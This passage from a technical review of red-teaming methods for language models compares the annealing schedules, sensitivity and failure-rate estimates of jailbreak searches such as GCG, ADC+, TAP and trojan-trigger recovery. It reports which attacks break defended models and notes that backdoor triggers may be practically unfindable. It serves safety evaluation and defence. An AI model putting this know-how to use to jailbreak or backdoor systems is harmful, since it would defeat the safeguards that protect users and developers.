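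Pairs of runs with the same starting suffix should not count towards n_AB, because a shared start could make them more alike. That leaves 380 pairs across schedules and 190 within each. To check whether chance could explain the value of S, the program can randomly swap the labels A and B for the two runs from each starting suffix, recalculate S, and repeat thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled results are as low as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

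The last column needs a similar check. If the share of failures in mode X varies between 65% and 85% across A's seeds, a drop to 25% is convincing evidence of a schedule effect, but a drop to 70% is not.

### Schedule against budget and objective

Many researchers would expect the schedule to make little difference in this experiment. They would argue that a larger budget makes up for a poor schedule, and that changing the objective or the allowed moves matters more than any schedule.

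The argument about budget is correct in principle, because enough independent runs will almost certainly find any failure that has some chance of turning up in a single run. Geretto and colleagues argue similarly that directed fuzzers only change the order of exploration, so an undirected fuzzer with enough resources will reach everything that a directed one can. They therefore tested only bugs that plain LibAFL had reached in at least one of ten week-long runs. This excludes any bug that only a directed search would have reached, so their experiment can't test the argument.

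In practice, it may not be possible to do enough runs. A failure with a hit rate of 1% under one schedule and 0.01% under another takes about a hundred times as many runs to find with the second. Some hit rates may also be zero, like those of the two ground states that slow quantum annealing never reached. In *AutoPI*, more attempts evidently did not make one strategy as varied as another. The strategy that refined a strong attack had used all 20 of its successful techniques by attempt 100, and the other 429 attempts added none, while the sweep rose from 24 techniques to 31 over the same period.

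The argument about objectives and moves has better support. *TROPT* (2026), a study of prompt optimization methods, measured how much a jailbreak gained from its hand-written template and how much from the search. A fixed row of 20 exclamation marks worked on 2% of the test instructions by itself and on 72% inside the template. Optimizing the suffix inside the template added at most about 6 percentage points. When one suffix had to work on ten instructions, two of the optimized versions did worse than the template alone. Changing the response opening that the search targets and adding a penalty for refusals have also produced much larger gains than sampling tokens at a higher temperature.

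Timm and colleagues found that very different ways of choosing attacks can expose the same weak areas. They compared expert-assembled attacks with random combinations on the two models that were easier to break. Across ten combinations of model and area of misuse, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. But both methods chose from the same pool of components. An area of misuse is also much broader than a failure mode, and the experts relied on a small set of techniques, while random search used many that they left out.

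The strongest evidence against this view is that the schedule can determine whether a search works at all. Changing only the sparsity schedule raised one relaxation attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 0% to 96%, and searches that started from weakened models succeeded on many requests where direct searches failed. Both results compare how many requests an attack succeeds on within a given budget, and it remains unclear how much more budget the weaker searches would have needed. Ordinary cooling of token swaps has only small measured effects on success rates, and we can't tell from the published averages whether the schedule changes which requests the attacks succeed on.

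A tester who wants to find more failures should therefore try different objectives and starting prompts before fine-tuning a cooling rate. Splitting the runs between two schedules is still an easy precaution. Suppose one failure mode has a hit rate of 10% under schedule A and 1% under B, and another has the reverse. Twenty runs of A have a 16% chance of finding both modes, while ten runs of each schedule have a 47% chance. If the two schedules have the same hit rates, the only downside of splitting the runs is the effort of setting up the second schedule.

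## Measuring how often a search misses failures that exist

The sensitivity of a search is the probability that it reports a failure when one exists. Nobody can measure it on a model whose failures are unknown, because a search that misses everything looks the same as a search with nothing to find. Some researchers therefore construct cases with known failures, while others go back to old tests in which a later attack found a failure that an earlier one had missed.

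### Targets with a guaranteed solution

*Claudini* includes a task with a known solution. The search has to find 15 tokens that make a model output a target string of ten tokens, drawn at random from the vocabulary. The prompt contains only those 15 tokens, and refusal training is unlikely to block a random string. A solution exists because 15 tokens are enough to hold the target and a short instruction to repeat it.

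The best existing method on Qwen-2.5-7B was I-GCG+LSGM, a GCG variant. A standard tuning program then adjusted its settings over 100 trials, and AI agents wrote their own optimizers. The losses below are averages over the strings used for development.

| Search | Loss per token | Typical probability of each target token | Probability of the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 3.78 | 2% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
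| Same method after tuning | 1.70 | 18% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Best agent-designed optimizer | 0.12 | 89% | 30% |

To a tester who had only the existing methods, the model would wrongly seem almost impossible to control in this way. One agent noticed that it could put the target string into the starting input, and this reached a loss of 0.04 on new strings. The researchers excluded the trick because it doesn't measure the quality of an optimizer, but it proves that there were inputs with very low losses that the other searches could have found.

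Two of the agents' variants made almost no progress. Both were versions of ADC, the relaxation attack that tightens its limit on token mixtures as the loss falls. One set this limit separately at each position, according to how spread out the mixture was, and ended with a loss of 12.1. The other lowered a temperature along a cosine curve and ended at 11.9. A model that gave every token in Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000 the same probability would have a loss of ln 150,000, or about 11.9. These figures are comparable because the reported losses are averages per token. The paper's main formula sums over the target, but its appendix divides by the number of tokens. Without that division, the uniform model's loss over ten tokens would be about 119.

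These two results are weak evidence against cosine annealing or separate limits, because the agents tried only one setting of each, whereas they tried 46 further settings of the design that reached 0.12. The results do show that a search with a badly set schedule can run normally, use its whole budget and still end about where a uniform guess would.

The agents' program randomly perturbs stalled runs to help them escape local minima. It runs several searches in parallel and counts how many steps each has gone without improving. When a count passes a limit, the program replaces the tokens at some positions with random ones and continues that search. A later version first returns to the best mixture the search has found, so that the perturbation starts from a good solution. This is a form of reheating, timed by the loss rather than by a preset schedule.

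The escapes reached a loss of 0.37 after 21 further settings, and the version that returns to the best mixture reached 0.90 after five. Both losses are well below the 1.41 of the best tuned existing method but above the 0.12 that the agents got without escapes. Unequal tuning may account for some of the difference.

Sensitivity on one model is also a poor guide to sensitivity on another. The table gives losses on new random strings. The tuning program had worked on Qwen only, while the agents had developed their optimizers on Qwen, then Llama-2 and then a third model, Gemma-7B:

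| Search | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 |
| T-GCG | 11.63 | 9.69 |
| Best agent-designed optimizer | 0.27 | 4.49 |

The agents' optimizer was far ahead on Qwen but did worse than tuned GCG on Llama-2. Tuning improved ADC on Qwen but ruined it on Llama-2, where a uniform guess has a loss of 10.4. A tester who tuned ADC on Qwen and then used it to search Llama-2 would have found nothing, for reasons unrelated to Llama-2's safety.

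T-GCG, the version of GCG with two temperatures, did much worse than plain GCG on both models. One likely cause is that its temperature for choosing suffixes is proportional to the loss. Random strings start with a very high loss, so the search starts at a high temperature, which may keep the loss from falling. These results use T-GCG's original settings, and a smaller proportionality constant might have avoided the problem.

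### Finding the answers by brute force

A tester can also try a huge number of inputs first, note which ones work, and then check whether the search finds any. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, did this with GPT-2, a small early language model:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as one that ends in "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, either every possible one or a million random ones, and record the model's next token each time. Here it is nearly always "Obama".
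3. Choose the rarest continuation as the target. For example, an opening bracket earlier in the text can lead the model to close the bracket instead.
4. Ask the attack to find a sequence that produces this target.

Each test was built so that a brute-force search passes it, so an attack that fails has missed a solution that exists. ARCA, an attack that swaps tokens one position at a time, passed 11.1% of the tests, and GBDA, the early relaxation attack, passed 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to adjust, which makes the task easier, ARCA passed 30.6% and GBDA passed 9.5%.

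Carlini and colleagues set the difficulty so that about one sequence in a million works. At that rate, randomly guessing 256,000 candidates, the number in a standard GCG run, would succeed 23% of the time, about twice as often as ARCA. A tester should therefore run a random search of the same size for comparison. If the attack does no better, its sensitivity comes from the number of tries, not its schedule.

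In the same paper, ARCA and GBDA made Vicuna produce toxic text in at most 8% of attempts. Based on the test, the researchers concluded that these attacks were too weak to show whether Vicuna was robust, and conjectured that a better one would succeed. They turned out to be right. GCG appeared the following month, and Vicuna has since failed on nearly every harmful request in GCG tests.

Finding test cases by brute force takes so many model calls that the researchers used only GPT-2, and they searched for odd continuations rather than harmful behaviour. Brute force also can't find cases that occur much less than once in the number of inputs tried. A sample of a million inputs would almost never include a failure that occurs once in 10¹² inputs, and testers most need an optimizer for failures that rare.

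### Planted triggers

Training can put a known failure into a model. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a public competition, used language models that its organizers had trained to output certain harmful strings after certain trigger texts. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Competitors received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

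The organizers gave each entry two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when the model received the competitor's trigger. The other, called recall, measured how closely the competitor's triggers matched the planted ones. Both run from 0 to 1 and depend on shared word sequences.

| Method | Output matches target | Triggers match planted ones |
|---|---|---|
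| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team could force almost any target, yet its triggers resembled the planted ones no more than random sentences did. Sentences similar to the example triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 through accidental overlap. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026), a later look at the same competition, reaches the same conclusion, reporting a best recall only 0.027 above random sampling. It suggests that the gap between forcing a target and recovering its trigger grows with model size, but this is untested.

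So the same search can have a sensitivity near 99% or near zero, depending on what counts as a find. The winning search almost always finds an input that produces the forbidden string if one exists, but it is no use for determining whether someone has hidden a particular trigger in the model. The inputs it found may have worked just as well on a model without planted triggers, which the tester can check by running the same search on the original model.

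Slower cooling would not have recovered the planted triggers. When competitors started a search at a planted trigger, small changes often lowered the loss, so the optimizer moved away from it. The organizers partly corrected this in the final round, where improving on a planted trigger took more steps, but many triggers were still not local minima, so even a perfect search for the lowest loss would return other inputs.

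The two GCG results also show how much the set-up matters. The winning team noticed that a known trigger for one target text was a good starting point when searching for triggers for another, even when the two texts had nothing in common. It kept a pool of successful inputs and started new searches from them, which is close to continuation. Maloyan and colleagues do not separate the effect of this pool from the team's other changes, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.068 to 0.987 came from better starting points.

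A skilled saboteur may also be able to hide a trigger that no practical search can find. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding it could be as hard as breaking a code, although published work has demonstrated this only for toy models. If this also holds for realistic models, no test set can establish how often a search would miss such a saboteur's triggers.

### Old tests that a later attack overturned

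Past attacks on models provide test cases that nobody had to plant. Zephyr-R2D2 is a version of the chat model Zephyr that its developers trained against token-level attacks such as GCG. Hu and colleagues tested it on 200 harmful requests with ADC+, which runs ADC and then finishes with GCG steps, and compared their result with published figures for other attacks. Two of those attacks, PAIR and the related attack TAP, work in plain language. TAP explores several rewordings at once and drops the weakest.

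| Attack | Ordinary Zephyr | Zephyr-R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| ADC+ | 100% | 26.5% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

The extra training removed mostly failures that GCG could find. GCG found none afterward, but TAP still succeeded on 153 of the 200 requests, only 13 fewer than on the ordinary model.

GCG could not have found TAP's failures, because GCG adds a suffix to the request and TAP rewrites the whole prompt. ADC+ is a fairer comparison, since it also adjusts a 20-token suffix. ADC+ broke 53 requests, so working suffixes existed for at least those, but GCG found none of them. If GCG had even a 6% chance on each request, it would have had a 96% chance of breaking at least one. Its sensitivity on these requests was therefore probably below 6%, compared with about 90% on the ordinary model, so a sensitivity measured before a defence is added may be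 useless afterwards.

ADC+ differs from GCG in much more than its schedule, so the comparison doesn't show that a better schedule alone would have found those suffixes. Research on image classifiers has a cleaner test. In that research, the attacker may change each pixel slightly, and robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack makes this figure too high.

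The usual attack, projected gradient descent, moves the image by a fixed step each time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced the fixed step with a schedule called Auto-PGD. The first step is twice the largest change allowed to the image. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the model's error, or if the step size has stayed the same since the last check without producing a new best result. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and makes fine adjustments at the end.

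They compared this schedule with fixed step sizes on 43 models, using the same number of steps and three different loss functions. The table gives the average robust accuracy, where a lower figure means that the attack found more failures:

| Loss function | Best fixed step size | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

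Changing the schedule lowered the estimate by one or two percentage points, while changing the loss function lowered it by up to 5.5. This agrees with the evidence from prompt searches that the objective usually matters more than the schedule. But the fixed-step searches levelled off early in runs of 1,000 steps, whatever their step size, so more steps would not have made up the difference. Croce and Hein then combined Auto-PGD with two other kinds of attack and ran the combination on more than 50 published models. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than before. Those larger drops come from the whole combination, so they should not be credited to the schedule.

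The same thing has happened with language models. *Claudini* cites *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who broke a range of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each defence. The defences had looked stronger under fixed attacks.

Sensitivities estimated from old cases can be biased in either direction. Researchers write about the tests that a new attack overturned and seldom about the ones that held up, which makes old searches look worse than they were. But the cases include only failures that somebody eventually found, and counting the failures that every method has missed so far would lower every search's sensitivity.

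### A zero that could mean several things

For some results, it is still unclear whether the search or the model deserves the credit. Cakar and colleagues ran Soft-GCG, the relaxation attack with a falling temperature, on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3:

| Parameters | Success by prefix matching |
|---|---|
| 270 million | 100% |
| 1 billion | 57.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.6% |
| 12 billion | 0% |

The 100% is weak evidence because the smallest model's answers were incoherent. The judge probably doesn't explain the zero, since prefix matching usually overstates attack success, though it would miss an answer that apologized and then complied.

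Larger models may have better safety training, which fits the steady decline. Cakar and colleagues favour this explanation, but they also point out that Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, about twice that of Llama 3. For a 20-token suffix, Soft-GCG therefore has to adjust more than five million scores. Vocabulary size alone can't explain the decline, because all four models share the same vocabulary. But it could have weakened the search enough for a modest increase in difficulty to stop it.

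The Gemma runs may also have been too short. They had 500 steps, and in the team's experiments on Llama-2, 2,000 steps gave more consistent results. The team did not test the 27-billion-parameter model because the search had already found almost nothing on the 12-billion-parameter one.

Results on the random-string task hint that larger models can be harder to search even when safety training plays no part. GBDA, which uses the same kind of relaxation as Soft-GCG, reached a loss of 7.1 on Gemma-2-2B and 13.4 on Gemma-7B. GCG reached 1.8 and 5.0, respectively. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models belong to different generations and a fixed amount of computation allows fewer steps on the larger one. Still, the results mean that a success rate that falls with size is poor evidence of better safety training.

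The same task could help show whether safety training or a failed search explains the zero result. If Soft-GCG can make the 12-billion-parameter model output random strings in 500 steps, the optimizer works at that size and with that vocabulary, so safety training becomes the better explanation. If its loss stays near ln 262,000, or 12.5, the zero result is almost no evidence about safety. A tester could then raise the number of steps to 2,000 and 8,000, and separately restrict the search to 32,000 of the 262,000 tokens. The second change would show the effect of vocabulary size without changing the model's safety training.

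### Building a test set of known failures

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) made this sort of check routine for image classifiers. They make many altered copies of an image, some well inside the permitted change and some right at its limit. They replace the defended network's last layer with one that labels the inner copies 0 and the outer copies 1. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every outer copy is a known failure for the original image. They then run both the defence's own attack and a random search of about the same size on the modified network.

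The researchers applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the researchers broke the other two with stronger attacks. A failed test doesn't prove that a defence is weak, but it means the original evaluation can't support a claim that the defence is strong.

If a defence also has a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, an attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test, because the detector may rarely flag the planted cases. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a reversed test, in which the attack has to find a failure that the detector does flag. An attack that passes only one of the two tests doesn't account for the detector. The same applies to a language model behind a safety filter.

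A version for prompt searches could go as follows:

1. Choose a harmless target that the program can check exactly, such as a random string or a code word that the model has instructions never to output.
2. Collect several kinds of case. Use brute force to find rare inputs that work, train triggers into copies of the model, and add old failures that people or other methods found on the same model.
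3. Run every known input again and keep only the cases where it still works and the judge recognizes it.
4. For planted triggers, run the search on the original model as well. If it reaches the target there, the case doesn't test whether the search can find something planted.
5. Run a random search with the same number of model calls, and set aside the cases it solves easily.
6. Fix the schedule, budget and judge, hide the known inputs from whoever runs the search, and run it exactly as in the real test.
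7. Report the share of cases found, separately for each kind.

The last step needs enough cases to be informative. If a search finds 30 of 40 known failures, its sensitivity is probably between about 60% and 86%. To be 95% confident that the sensitivity is above 95%, a tester would need to find every failure in a set of at least 59. The cases also have to be reasonably independent, because fifty triggers from a single training run may all be easy to find, or all hard to find, for the same reason.

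A tester can compare two schedules by running both on the same cases, as in the overlap experiment. Unlike with an ordinary model, the tester then knows which failures both schedules missed.

The main weakness of such a test set is that planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Jung and Szyller (2026) give an example of easier ones in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They changed the labels of 1% of an image classifier's training pictures, trained the model with a standard defence, and then tested whether small changes to those pictures could bring back the original label. The attack succeeded on 91.1% of the pictures for which the model had learned the false label, compared with 36.8% for attacks on ordinary pictures. To expose the defence's worst cases, they had picked pictures that were likely to be close to the boundary between two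 labels. The attack was also easier because it pushed each picture towards its correct label. The 91.1% figure is therefore far too high as an estimate of the attack's sensitivity to natural failures.

In the trojan competition, by contrast, the search could force nearly every target but couldn't recover the planted triggers. Natural failures may also differ in kind from planted ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a longer research programme on planted triggers, treats natural trojans in language models as a separate topic.

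Testers can measure some of the difference between planted triggers and natural failures. Maloyan and colleagues describe two checks of how tightly training has fixed a trigger in a model. One starts a search at the planted trigger and records how far small changes can lower the loss. The other starts from random inputs and records how long the search takes to reach the target. A tester can run both checks on natural failures from the same model. The tester can also replace single tokens at random and record how often each kind of failure survives. If planted triggers stop working after any change while natural failures survive most changes, the two kinds probably have basins of very different sizes, and a search's success on one is a poor guide to its success on the other.

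The tester should keep the results of the checks separate, even when they agree. Suppose a search finds 90% of the planted triggers but only 20% of the old failures that other methods had found. An average of 55% would describe neither group. The 20% is the safer estimate for a new model, because nobody designed those failures to be found. It may still be too high, since the test set includes only old failures that other methods were able to find.

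## Estimating how common failures are with a ladder of temperatures

A red-team optimizer returns examples of failures but doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter one. That depends on the input distribution, which gives the probability of each input. It could describe past user requests, for example, or 20 tokens drawn at random. The failure probability is the chance that an input from this distribution makes the model fail. A sampler can estimate it by moving through a series, or ladder, of distributions that starts with the input distribution and gradually concentrates on failures.

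### Subset simulation

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability P is to draw N inputs at random and count the failures. When P is small, the relative error is about 1/√(NP), as Zuev (2015) explains in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. For P = 10⁻⁶, reaching a relative error of 10% takes 10⁸ samples.

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed subset simulation to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake. It replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique called multilevel splitting. Applied to prompts, with a failure defined as a loss below some limit, it works like this:

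1. Draw n inputs from the input distribution and compute their losses.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest losses, and set a threshold just above them.
3. Make small random changes to the kept inputs until there are n inputs again. Reject any change that takes the loss above the threshold, and accept the others at rates that preserve the input distribution below it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until at least a tenth of the inputs are failures.

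After L thresholds, the estimate is 0.1ᴸ times the share of failures in the last batch. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes five thresholds, after which about a tenth of the inputs fail. Each new batch of n inputs reuses a tenth of the old one, so the total is 5.5n samples, or 5,500 for n = 1,000. Plain sampling with 5,500 inputs would find no failures 99.5% of the time.

If all the samples were independent, each of the six factors of 0.1 would have a relative error of 9.5%, and their product would have a relative error of about 23%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 30,000 samples. The real error is larger because samples in the same chain resemble one another. In a test by Zuev with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, one run with 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰.

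For a language model, this is the probability of a low loss, which isn't the same as the probability of a forbidden answer.

### Annealed importance sampling

Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, uses a ladder of temperatures instead of thresholds. Let p(x) be the input distribution. At temperature T_k, the sampler aims for a distribution proportional to

p(x) × exp(−L(x)/T_k)

The first temperature, T₀, is infinite, which gives the ordinary distribution. A run draws x₀ from it, then takes a few Metropolis steps at each lower temperature, producing x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_K. The weight of the run is

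w = exp[−(1/T₁ − 1/T₀) L(x₀)] × … × exp[−(1/T_K − 1/T_{K−1}) L(x_{K−1})]

To estimate the failure probability, the tester multiplies each run's weight by exp(L(x_K)/T_K), sets the result to zero if the run didn't end in a failure, and averages over all runs. The exponential factor cancels the preference for low losses at the last temperature. A judge can decide what counts as a failure, so the loss only has to guide the sampler.

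For example, on a ladder with temperatures of infinity, 1 and 0.5, a run with losses of 3 at x₀ and 1 at x₁ has a weight of exp(−3) × exp(−1), or 0.018. If it ends in a failure with a loss of 0.2, it contributes 0.018 × exp(0.4), or 0.027, to the average.

Ordinary annealing doesn't find each failure mode with the right frequency. The weights correct for this, so the estimate converges to the true value as the number of runs grows, even if each run cools too fast to reach equilibrium.

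### How many temperatures the ladder needs

If neighbouring temperatures are too far apart, a few runs get enormous weights and dominate the average. Neal measures this with the effective sample size,

N / (1 + variance of the weights)

after dividing the weights by their average. In an idealized case where the sampler reaches equilibrium at every temperature, a ladder with K evenly spaced steps in 1/T needs exp(σ²/K) runs to match one independent sample. The constant σ² depends on how different the two ends of the ladder are. With σ² = 100:

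| Steps in the ladder | Runs per effective sample | Total steps per effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 220,000 |
| 20 | 148 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 370 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 270 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 330 |

The best ladder has about σ² steps, and using too few is much worse than using too many. Neal expects σ² to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, so a suffix twice as long would need about twice as many temperatures.

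Neal also tested the method on a distribution with a single peak in six dimensions. With the standard ladder of 200 distributions, 1,000 runs were equivalent to 472 independent samples. Halving the number of distributions lowered this to about 270, and doubling the number raised it to about 680.

### When the ladder misses a failure mode

Neal's next test had two separate peaks, or modes, one half as wide as the other but holding two thirds of the probability. Only 27 of 1,000 runs ended in the narrow mode, and doubling or quadrupling the number of distributions did not bring in more. The weights of those 27 runs were large enough to compensate, and the average weight was 0.000766, close to the true total of 0.000744, but the effective sample size was only 35.

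This happens for the same reason as with wide and deep basins in ordinary annealing. In six dimensions, a mode half as wide has 1/64 of the volume, so few runs enter it while the temperature is high. As 1/T rises from 0 to 1, the narrow mode holds more of the probability than the wide one only after about 0.86. The 27 runs match the narrow mode's share at a 1/T of about 0.12, which suggests that runs could no longer cross between the modes after that point. A finer ladder doesn't change how the probability is divided when the modes separate.

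With 100 runs, there is about a 7% chance that none reaches the narrow mode. Neal simulated this case by using the first 100 runs that ended in the wide mode. They gave an estimate of 0.000228 with a standard error of 0.000020. The estimate was 69% too low, even though the standard error was only 9% of the estimate.

### Which checks a missed mode can pass

The effective sample size can be higher when the sampler misses a mode. The standard error in Neal's simulated case implies an effective sample size of about 56 from 100 runs, compared with 35 from 1,000 runs in the full test, which found both modes and gave nearly the right answer. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one only shows that the runs had similar weights in the regions they reached.

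Running several independent ladders is a better check if each has a reasonable chance of finding the missing mode. In Neal's example, a second set of 100 runs would find it about 93% of the time. The check is much weaker for a mode that is harder to enter.

Suppose a model has two failure modes, A with a probability of 10⁻⁷ and B with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷. Only one input in 10,000 lies in the region from which small changes lead to B. A subset simulation with n = 1,000 has a 90% chance of drawing no input from that region. If it draws none, it climbs towards A and gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁷ for the total failure probability, a tenth of the true value. Five independent ladders would all miss B 61% of the time. The occasional ladder that finds B gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁵, so a tester who discards it as an outlier removes the only evidence of the more common failure mode.

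A reverse run starts from a failure and raises the temperature through the same ladder. Neal's proof implies that the average of 1/w over such runs estimates the reciprocal of what the forward runs estimate, as long as the starting points follow the coldest distribution. If the two directions disagree by a large amount, at least one of them is wrong.

But reverse runs can miss the same mode if they start only from failures the ladder has already found. With Neal's figures, reverse runs from the wide mode would give about 0.00025, close to the forward estimate of 0.000228, while runs from the narrow mode would give about 0.018, roughly 80 times that estimate. A tester should therefore start some reverse runs from failures that people or other search methods have found. These starting points won't follow the coldest distribution exactly, but a gap this large would still be a warning that the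 forward runs may have missed a mode.

Parallel tempering lets samples move back up the ladder, which gives them more chances to enter a missed mode. Zuev also recommends plain sampling as a robust check, but it works only for failures common enough to appear in the sample.

### Sampling failures in robots and power grids

Engineers also use ladders to find a varied set of failures without estimating their probability. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) starts with simulated conditions, such as wind or power-line faults, drawn from their ordinary distribution. The sampler gradually gives more weight to conditions that cause serious failures. Between rounds, the program adjusts the system's design to withstand the failures found so far.

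Dawson and Fan compared their sampler with tuning a design on random conditions and with using gradient descent to find failures. In simulated drone formations and power grids, both alternatives appeared to fix every failure they predicted, but 100,000 random test cases revealed many more. Only the sampler accurately predicted how badly its own designs could perform. They also found that the ladder was not always needed, so the advantage may come from sampling many failures instead of optimizing for the worst.

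Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, extended the method to systems that use cameras and gave it an explicit schedule. In round i of N, the severity of a failure counts with strength

τ = 1 − exp(−αi/N)

where 0 gives ordinary conditions and 1 the full failure distribution. The setting α matters because the schedule never quite reaches 1. It ends at 0.95 for α = 3 but only 0.63 for α = 1. In a test with a small physical car, the repaired driving policy was five times safer than the original, although the comparison used only 20 random conditions.

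### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared estimates of rare-event probabilities with known values. The tests used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token. To find the known values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events.

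Their importance sampling methods draw inputs that favour the target token, then reweight them to correct for that bias. One uses Metropolis steps based on GCG's token swaps, at a single temperature instead of a ladder. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones without searching for inputs. Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, and both beat plain sampling. The version based on GCG did best on the larger models.

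Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates because the methods often returned zero, which the study's error measure can't score. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester of a new model wouldn't have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses an error measure that can score estimates of zero. On the same models, importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's new method applies subset simulation to the activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because its errors were mostly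 overestimates.

Working with activations avoids the difficulty of searching over tokens, but creates a problem similar to the discretization gap, because the sampler may find activations that no real text produces. The method also relies on a fitted description of ordinary activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in that description, and more sampling would not have fixed them. They don't regard the estimates as guaranteed limits on the true probability.

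### Rare answers to a single prompt

Deployed models usually choose their answers partly at random, so a prompt may fail only once in a million attempts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the study of such rare events as "still in its infancy". In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model but periodically shift sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure, using the model's internal representations to choose them. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on both small and large models.

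The alternative is to sample from a different model that fails more often, then reweight the answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that this can go wrong even when the second model produces many failures. If the second model rarely produces a kind of failure that is relatively common in the original, the few examples get very large weights. If it produces no examples of that kind, the estimate is too low, and the error can't be detected from the weights. A continuation search through weakened models can miss failures for a similar reason.

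### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risk grows with the number of prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. For n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

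With 100,000 prompts that each fail once in 100,000 attempts, this is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

The forecast assumes that −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If −ln p is 10 for 100 prompts and 8 for 1,000, the factor is 0.8, and the value for 100,000 prompts is 8 × 0.8², or 5.1. The highest elicitation probability then rises from 0.03% for 1,000 prompts to 0.6% for 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate the trend from the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

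Researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts about hazardous substances to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

They also used the forecasts to decide which of two attacker models should get the red-teaming budget. The forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the resulting elicitation probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

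The forecast assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. It can also miss a rare failure mode. If one prompt in a million triggers a separate weakness, a test set of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no such prompt, so the ten highest probabilities won't reflect it.

### Rare in use but easy to find

A low failure probability in ordinary use limits how many failures ordinary users are likely to meet. With a probability of 10⁻¹², a billion requests would produce 0.001 failures on average. It doesn't limit a deliberate attacker, who chooses inputs from a different distribution. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of an input and q(x) the attacker's, then

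attacker's failure rate ≤ ordinary failure rate × largest value of q(x)/p(x)

An attacker who has found one working prompt can send it every time. The ratio for that prompt is 1/p(x), which can be so large that the limit is uninformative.

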